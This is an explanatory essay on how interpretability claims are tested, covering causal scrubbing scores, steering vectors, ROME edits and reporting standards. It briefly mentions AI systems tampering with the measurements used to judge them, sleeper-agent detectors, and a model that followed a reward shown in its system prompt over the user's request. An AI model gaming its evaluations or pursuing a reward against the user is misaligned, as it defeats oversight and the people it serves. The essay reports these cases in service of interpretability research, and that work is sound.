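The first test case was a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. A string is balanced if it has the same number of opening and closing parentheses and never closes one that it hasn't opened. Redwood's basic account was that two heads check the count and whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis, while a third checks the nesting depth. Redwood then gave three more detailed versions, the first specifying how the network computes the count, the second how it checks the depth, and the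 third both. For comparison, the table includes a constant guess that each string has a 26% chance of being balanced, since 26% of the strings are.

| Explanation tested | Loss | Score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which head checks what | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, and how the count works | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| The same, and how the depth check works | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| All of these together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
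| *Constant guess* | 0.57 | 87% | 74% |
| *Shuffled labels* | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The full account combined as many as 51 inputs in one run and scored 72%, but the constant guess, which ignores the string, would score 87%. The 72% is therefore not the share of the mechanism that the researchers had understood. Both scores are high because the baseline shuffles the labels. This network is almost always certain of its answer, so shuffling produces confident errors with an enormous loss, and almost anything scores well by comparison. The researchers defended the baseline by saying that they wanted to explain the guesses this network makes, including its overconfidence. Accuracy gives them some support, since the scrubbed network gets 82% of strings right and always answering "unbalanced" gets 74%.

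The second case was induction heads, which continue repeated text. If "Dursley" has already appeared, such a head responds to the next "Durs" by attending to the earlier occurrence and predicting "ley". An attention head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each earlier position, and copies a value from where they match. On the simple account, queries and values come straight from the words, and keys come from an earlier head that copies each word onto the position after it. A companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, tested this in a two-layer model. The claim about queries scored 51% by itself, the one about keys 79% and the one about values 90%, but all three together scored 35%.

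Here 0% stood for the loss when the induction heads processed an unrelated text (0.213) and 100% for the loss of the intact model (0.160), so the figures are not comparable with those for parentheses. They are comparable with one another, and the researchers used them to revise the account:

- Letting the induction heads draw on all the heads in the first layer, through their average attention to the current and previous words, raised the score to 62%.
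- Letting queries and keys depend on the last three words raised it to 76%.
- Some first-layer heads look at every earlier copy of the current word. Treating three of them, in the queries, as if they looked only at the current word raised it to 86%.

An intermediate version reached 91% by leaving those heads and the copying head unscrubbed. Redwood preferred the 86% version because its claims were more definite.

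### Errors that the test does not catch

If two features have the same value on every input in the dataset, they permit the same swaps, so causal scrubbing cannot show which one the network uses. Features that are only correlated are nearly as hard to tell apart. Redwood's first account of the parenthesis checker scored 88% even though it left out the check on the opening character. Adding that check raised the score to 93%, but the 88% score alone would not have shown that something specific was missing.

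An explanation can also score too well because it omits components that work against the behaviour, such as the two opposing heads on the name task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main heads add 4 to the logit difference, some backup heads add 1, and the opposing heads subtract 2, for a total of 3. If the explanation includes only the main heads, the program scrambles everything else. The scrambled contributions average out to zero, so the logit difference rises to 4. The explanation seems more than complete, and the researcher has no reason to look for the backup heads.

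Worse, a false explanation can feed the right answers into the network. Redwood's example is a game in which a player has to guess the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled code that the network cannot compute. In easy rounds a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Saying "I don't know" always earns 0. The network guesses in easy rounds and abstains in hard ones, which earns an average of 0.25 points a round if both kinds are equally common. If someone claims that the network outputs the correct bit in hard rounds, the program may replace a hard round whose answer is 1 with any easy round in which the network guesses 1. It does so half the time, and each time the network's output matches the hard round's answer. Although the claim is false, the average rises to about 2.6 points, ten times what the real network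 earns.

As a remedy, Redwood proposed letting an opponent add details to the explanation and seeing whether the score changes sharply. In the game, adding that the network abstains in hard rounds would end the cheating. The remedy remained a proposal because the researchers did not work out how to combine two explanations that divide up the network's computation in incompatible ways. Causal scrubbing also requires exact matches, so it can't swap inputs that are only similar on a continuous quantity, and for a very specific claim the dataset may contain no second input that matches. In the worst case, the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the explanation.

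### A dispute about what the scores are for

A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, a coauthor, wrote that his biggest regret was thinking he knew how to interpret the scores. A score of 95% would have suggested an essentially correct explanation. The actual scores could mean that the explanations were missing minor details or were too incomplete to be useful.

Shlegeris was harsher in a later review of the work, though he still considered the score the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour one has explained. He thought the work's main contribution was negative, because it showed that induction heads were not the simple circuit many had described and gave mediocre results for the name task as well. Redwood stopped working on interpretability soon afterwards. Shlegeris doubts that anyone has produced, or will produce, a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy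 size, so he sees little point in measuring faithfulness. He thinks researchers who use a model's internals should instead show that their methods help with a practical task, such as detecting when an AI system has tampered with the measurements people use to judge it.

Lawrence Chan, also an author, replied that the method had seen more use than this suggested. He had checked published explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of clock faces), and they held up quite well. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. Chan agreed, though, that the method was unpopular partly because it kept showing that explanations were not very faithful. The successes he cited all come from very small models, so they show that an explanation can pass the test but don't refute Shlegeris's claim about larger models.

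Interpretability teams at two large laboratories have since moved towards practical tasks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda described grounding the work in proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for such problems that researchers can test on today's models. Anthropic's team long aimed to understand networks completely by breaking their mechanisms into interpretable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within about 18 months, mostly because of urgency. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their output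 reveals less, and investigators need to find out why models have misbehaved.

Redwood's scores left open how good an explanation has to be. A practical task settles that, since an explanation is good enough if it gets the job done. But a tool can do its job without any true explanation behind it, as the linear detector for sleeper agents might. Some practical tasks also still depend on whether an explanation is true. Lindsey notes that investigations often depend on which factors drove a model's decision. Naming those factors is a causal claim about one episode, which is narrower than a full account of the network but can be false in the same ways.

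### What a good score still leaves open

Several explanations that contradict one another may all get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check nearly every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 sub-networks that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, there were 536 consistent ways to assign logic gates to the neurons in each sub-network. They also took two different algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that responded to swaps exactly as each algorithm required. Both algorithms got perfect scores, at 159 locations in total.

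Going from two to five neurons per layer raised the median number of valid circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues did not use causal scrubbing. They tested whether a sub-network works with everything else deleted, which is an easier test than whether it works with everything else scrambled. The result for the two algorithms is harder to dismiss because it relies on swaps between inputs. Nobody knows whether large language models allow as many rival explanations, because nobody can list them all.

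The method of analysis might also produce a plausible explanation of anything it was applied to. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper shows a similar result in a BERT with random weights, where a probe still predicts the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. It recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and reporting only what exceeds that result. This comparison is most useful for methods that search for an explanation, such as distributed alignment search.

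A network with fully random weights is a poor comparison for causal scrubbing because it performs no better than chance, which puts the denominator of the score close to zero. A partly trained copy, which the paper also suggests, avoids this problem. The paper calls beating a random network a low bar, and that test would not have helped choose between the rival explanations for XOR, because the trained network really did support all of them.

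Researchers can also test whether a circuit has the properties they claim for it. Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned such claims into formal hypotheses and tested them on published circuits. A circuit for completing code documentation passed the test for minimality, which requires that a circuit have no superfluous parts. But for two of the circuits, removing 20% of the connections barely changed how well they approximated the model.

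The score itself is an estimate from a limited number of runs, and researchers often watch it come in and stop when it looks convincing. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a correction. The researcher first states which population of inputs and interventions the claim covers, and then computes an interval for the average score over that population. For $n$ tests fixed in advance and a permitted error rate $\delta$, a standard bound puts the true average within

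$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the measured one. With 2,000 tests and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 0.03. If the researcher may look at any time and stop at will, the margin widens to 0.07. A more elaborate method, which takes advantage of scores that vary little, narrows it to about 0.005 while still allowing early looks.

Asiaee applied this to the name task in GPT-2 Small, copying heads' activations from clean runs into corrupted ones. A circuit of 13 heads recovered 0.972 of the normal logit difference, and the three name movers alone recovered 0.964. The other ten heads may still matter despite this small gap, because the name movers' clean activations already contain the earlier heads' results. The score also caps recovery at 100%, which hides the overshoot that can occur when a circuit leaves out opposing heads.

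Stating the population is important because the result can depend heavily on it. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, Asiaee cut one layer from 512 neurons to 256 and compared the reduced network with the original while swapping activations between images. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each remaining neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when that chance was 50%.

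## Testing a claim by steering or editing the model

Researchers also test claims by trying to produce a new behaviour, reasoning that if they understand a mechanism, they can change it. They can steer the model by adding a vector to its activations during a run, or edit it by changing its weights, which makes the effect last.

Someone who claims that a direction represents sentiment should be able to turn a review negative by changing that direction. If the review stays positive, that is evidence against the claim. A successful edit doesn't prove that they understand the model, however. Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) reliably changes a model's behaviour without requiring the people who run it to know anything about the model's internals.

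An edit can fail even when the claim it tests is true, because it was made at the wrong strength or in the wrong layer, or changed too few components. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A failed edit to one of these neurons would therefore be weak evidence that the neuron plays no part. A failed edit is strong evidence only against a claim that specified the edit and its result in advance.

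### What a steering test should compare

The usual steering intervention is

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $h$ is the residual stream at some layer, $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is its strength. The simplest way to get $v$ is to average the activations on examples of the behaviour and subtract the average on examples without it. Researchers can also train $v$ by gradient descent to make the desired responses more likely, or take it from a sparse autoencoder.

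Successful steering at a single strength is weak evidence, since weak steering may do nothing and strong steering may ruin the text. In 2024, Anthropic steered its model Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and political ideology. The company tracked side effects with MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and found a "sweet spot" of usable strengths shared by all 29 features.

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring both sides of this trade-off. Intervention success rate is how often strengthening a feature makes its topic appear in the output. Coherence is whether the text is still grammatical, consistent and relevant to the prompt, as rated by another language model. The tests used ten simple topics, such as coffee and chess, and 210 open-ended prompts, chosen because these topics could plausibly come up in the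 responses, as they would not in the answer to a calculus problem. Since the same $\alpha$ can be a large change for one method and a small one for another, the paper compared methods by how far each had moved the activation.

On four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, steering worked best with directions from the logit lens, which reads activations through the model's own output vocabulary. Directions from probes and sparse autoencoders did less well. But steering often made the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better than steering.

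If a prompt works as well as a steering vector, the vector isn't much use for controlling the model, but it may still represent what researchers claim it does. To test that claim, they need to compare its effect with that of random vectors of the same length, because any large change to the model's activations may disturb the behaviour.

The result can also depend on which behaviour researchers measure. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four models while the models either answered a questionnaire about risk or performed a risk-taking task. They used vectors from nine methods and the same steering strength in both settings. The directions that changed the questionnaire answers were largely separate from those that changed the choices in the task. A researcher who used only the questionnaire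 could easily mistake a direction that changes how a model describes itself for one that controls its risk-taking.

### One vector that steers four tasks

If a direction represents a concept, a larger $\alpha$ should produce more of that concept, and the sum of two such vectors should produce both concepts. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed counterexamples to both in ordinary language models. He trained the vectors by gradient descent, rewarding the desired responses and penalising unnecessary departures from the model's normal output.

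In the first experiment, a single learned vector $v$ steered the model towards a different task at each of four learned strengths, without affecting the other three tasks. One task was to write with negative sentiment, for example about a weekly visit to the corner shop. In the second experiment, two learned vectors each steered well for their own task, but their sum steered for a third, unrelated task.

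A handful of neurons is enough to behave like this. Write $[x]_+$ for a neuron that outputs $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and let $s$ be the distance that steering has moved the activation along $v$. The combination

$$[s-1]_+ - 2[s-2]_+ + [s-3]_+$$

equals 1 at $s = 2$ and 0 at $s = 4$. A second combination, with 2 more subtracted inside each bracket, equals 0 at $s = 2$ and 1 at $s = 4$. If the first combination triggers task A and the second triggers task B, the same vector produces A at strength 2 and B at strength 4.

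For sums, take an activation with two coordinates $(x, y)$, both starting at zero, and three neurons:

| Vector added | $[x-y-1]_+$ | $[y-x-1]_+$ | $[x+y-3]_+$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2, 0)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $(0, 2)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Large language models have hundreds of thousands of neurons, so a search has plenty of such combinations to exploit.

Hewitt defends optimised vectors against the objection that they are unnatural and that vectors made from averages or sparse autoencoders would behave better. He argues that averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd objects too, and that trained vectors steer better and damage the text less. He also asks anyone who relies on naturalness to define it. That is a fair request, but better steering doesn't make a vector more natural. Optimisation may have found a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, like the dormant pathways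 behind illusory patches.

Hewitt accepts that some directions may be linear, and his experiments don't show how often the effect of a vector obtained another way would change with strength. But they do invalidate the common inference that $v$ is a model's direction for negativity if adding it at one strength makes the model write negative reviews. At another strength, the same $v$ may do something unrelated. Testing several strengths and combinations would identify such a vector.

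### Neurons chosen by what they appear to do

A steering vector is stronger evidence if nobody optimised it for the behaviour it is supposed to produce. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered with single neurons. A neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, so one can steer with that vector without training. They chose neurons by the passages that activate them most, by automated descriptions, and by a tool that translates a neuron's output into words. The chosen neurons steered about as well as trained methods.

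The researchers first formed a view of what the neuron does, and the behaviour then matched it. The neuron also writes this vector in ordinary runs, so the model does produce this direction, although steering doesn't show how much it matters there. This doesn't contradict Hewitt, but it suggests that directions with a simple, readable effect are common enough to find by inspection.

The inspection has to cover the neuron's output as well as the inputs that activate it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that adds the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

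Features with similar-looking descriptions can also have different effects when steered. For a 2026 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, researchers collected ten groups of three to five features whose descriptions looked alike. In each group, only one feature had a steering effect on the given prompt.

*Steerable by Design* (2026) describes a model built to be steered through labelled units. Choosing units whose descriptions matched a one-sentence request produced a vector with a cosine similarity of only 0.03 to one fitted on examples, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A learned correction raised this to 0.41. A low similarity doesn't by itself show that the steering would fail, because very different vectors can steer towards the same behaviour.

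### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

The best-known dispute about the converse concerns factual knowledge. In 2022 Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a method for locating facts in a model, and ROME, a method for changing them. Causal tracing is activation patching with noise as the corruption. The researcher runs the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of", then runs it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle". In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then repeats the noisy run, but restores the activations from the clean run at one word, in one layer or a few adjacent layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers to 0.462, the effect is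 0.461/0.922, or one half.

On average the effects were largest in fairly early layers, so Meng and colleagues edited there. ROME changes the matrix $W$ through which a layer's neurons write to the residual stream. Let $k$ be the neurons' activation on the subject, and $v^*$ an output that would make the model name a different city. The simplest suitable edit is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}.$$

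The added matrix is rank-one, meaning it is the product of one column and one row. With $k = (1, 2)$, $Wk = (3, 1)$ and $v^* = (0, 5)$, the edit adds $(-3, 4)$ to the layer's output for this subject. It adds nothing for a subject with activation $(2, -1)$, but it adds a fifth of the change for one with activation $(1, 0)$, which is an unwanted side effect. ROME uses statistics from a large body of text to keep these side effects small.

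A rank-one edit is closely related to steering. Adding a matrix $ab^\top$ to a layer's weights $W$ changes its output on an activation $x$ to $Wx + (b^\top x)\,a$, so the edit adds a fixed vector $a$ with a strength that depends on the input. In late 2026 a widely read post described how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had improved a small Qwen model's mathematics by writing a program that changed the Qwen model's weights, and presented this as a model reasoning natively about weights. Zhi Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, showed that the edit is equivalent to steering with an input-dependent strength. GPT-6 Astra had found that the small model often got stuck repeating itself, and built a direction from short synthetic examples with and without repetition. Building that direction takes some understanding of the failure, but much less insight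 into the weights than many readers inferred.

Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing identifies the best layer to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly, and edited each fact at several layers. Their main measure, the rewrite score, is the increase in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible increase. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the score is 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

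If facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, a larger tracing effect should go with a higher rewrite score. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%.

The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% everywhere except the last layer, so much of the variance in scores probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the rest. Scores in the other layers were so close to the maximum that tracing had little variation left to predict. But the high scores also show that edits can work in layers where tracing found little of the fact. Hase and colleagues also tried a version of the task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to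 restore the correct answer despite noise added to the subject. Tracing did predict success on this version, though much less well than the choice of layer did.

Makelov and colleagues explained how an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact. Let $x$ be the activations of a layer's neurons and $W$ the layer's output weights. Subtracting $(v^\top x)\,v$ from $x$ changes the layer's output by $-(v^\top x)\,Wv$, as would a rank-one edit that adds $ab^\top$ to $W$, with $a = Wv$ and $b = -v$. Working backwards from ROME's edits in GPT-2 XL, they found directions whose subtraction had roughly the same effect as the edits over a wide range of middle layers. When they removed the part of each direction that cannot influence the output, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. The edits can therefore use the same dormant pathways as illusory patches. An edit can add a new fact to a layer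 if the layer's neurons respond distinctively to the subject and its output can affect the answer, even if the layer never stored the old fact.

### Optimised edits at random locations

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested the converse on truthfulness. Earlier work had used probes to pick 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model, and steered them to make its answers more truthful. Wang and Veitch first steered 16 random sets of 16 heads for comparison. Steering the probe-chosen heads worked significantly better ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), and steering random heads often had no noticeable effect. Many researchers would have accepted this as a successful control.

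They then replaced the steering vectors with optimised edits, trained on pairs of truthful and untruthful answers. The best edit at the probe-chosen heads did about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, but edits at the random heads were often just as good. They also tested edits to 24 single heads. Five of these matched full fine-tuning too, and none of those five heads had high probe accuracy.

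The random heads had failed earlier because their steering vectors were poor. The original vectors and the choice of heads came from the same activation statistics, which favoured the probe-chosen heads. This undermines both readings of the saying, because the failed edits had wrongly suggested that the random heads could not control truthfulness, and the successful edits did not identify a special location.

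The single-head edit is somewhat less local than it sounds. It writes through one head, but its strength depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, so it can use information from the others. The result also covers only one behaviour in one model, and the probe-chosen heads kept a slight advantage when the model had to choose between fixed answers. Even so, a fair control should optimise the edits at random locations as thoroughly as those at the favoured ones.

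### What to report

Since an edit can succeed for several reasons, a paper should state the assumptions under which its success supports the proposed mechanism. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose a rule adapted from econometrics, where researchers routinely state the conditions that allow them to infer a particular cause from their data. For a claim that a model uses direction $v$ to represent negative sentiment, their five requirements might come out like this:

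1. State whether the claim is causal. Here it is, because it concerns what the model uses.
2. Name the strategy: adding $v$ at several strengths and comparing the effect with random vectors.
3. List the assumptions, including that the effect travels by a route the model uses in ordinary runs.
4. Test at least one of them, for instance by checking whether that route also responds to naturally negative reviews.
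5. Explain what remains if the assumption fails: adding $v$ makes the text negative, but $v$ may not be how the model represents negativity.

Lin and Liu summarise their case as "validation is not identification". Two people coded 30 interpretability papers for them, and neither found a section dedicated to such assumptions. But the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they were very unlikely to find a section in the body of a paper. A smaller audit that searched the main text of ten papers is better evidence. It also found no dedicated section, though six papers discussed their assumptions in part.

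For sparse autoencoders, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and set out more specific checks. An autoencoder rewrites an activation $h$ as $b + Dz$, where $z$ holds the feature strengths, $D$ their directions and $b$ a constant. The rewriting is imperfect, so replacing $h$ with an edited version $b + Dz'$ also deletes whatever the autoencoder missed. The survey recommends keeping the error:

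$$h' = h + D(z' - z).$$

Suppose $h = (10, 4)$, the autoencoder reconstructs it as $(9, 5)$, and the edit adds $(2, 0)$. Simple replacement gives $(11, 5)$, which mixes the edit with the reconstruction error. The corrected formula gives $(12, 4)$.

Even a clean edit supports only a claim about what the edit does. For a claim about the unmodified model, Lamsiyah and colleagues also ask for tests of alternative pathways and of the downstream connections that the explanation proposes. Using replacement values that occur naturally helps keep the edited activation realistic.

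They treat usefulness for control as a separate claim, to be tested against its own baselines. In one benchmark on making a model answer in a chosen language, a plain difference of averages scored 84.5, while a version built from autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so we can't attribute the gap to the autoencoder alone.

Evidence for a claim is especially valuable when it comes from a different method than the one that suggested the claim. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions often contain false details about the text that produced the activation, so the researchers treated them as hypotheses and checked them by other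 means.

After Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 read "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description of its activations suggested that it planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. They suggest that the other attempts may have failed because the plan matters more in another layer, because it is spread over several words, or because the activations were reconstructed imperfectly. The successes may also reflect a general push towards the word "mouse", which the edited description contained.

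A second test avoids that problem because the edited words name no particular answer. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt showed a reward for even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering with the difference produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. Both tests still depend on the second model, which was trained together with the first.

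Their explanation of another fault has more independent support. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The model still answered one prompt in Russian after the researchers changed the word "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training examples, and later found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.
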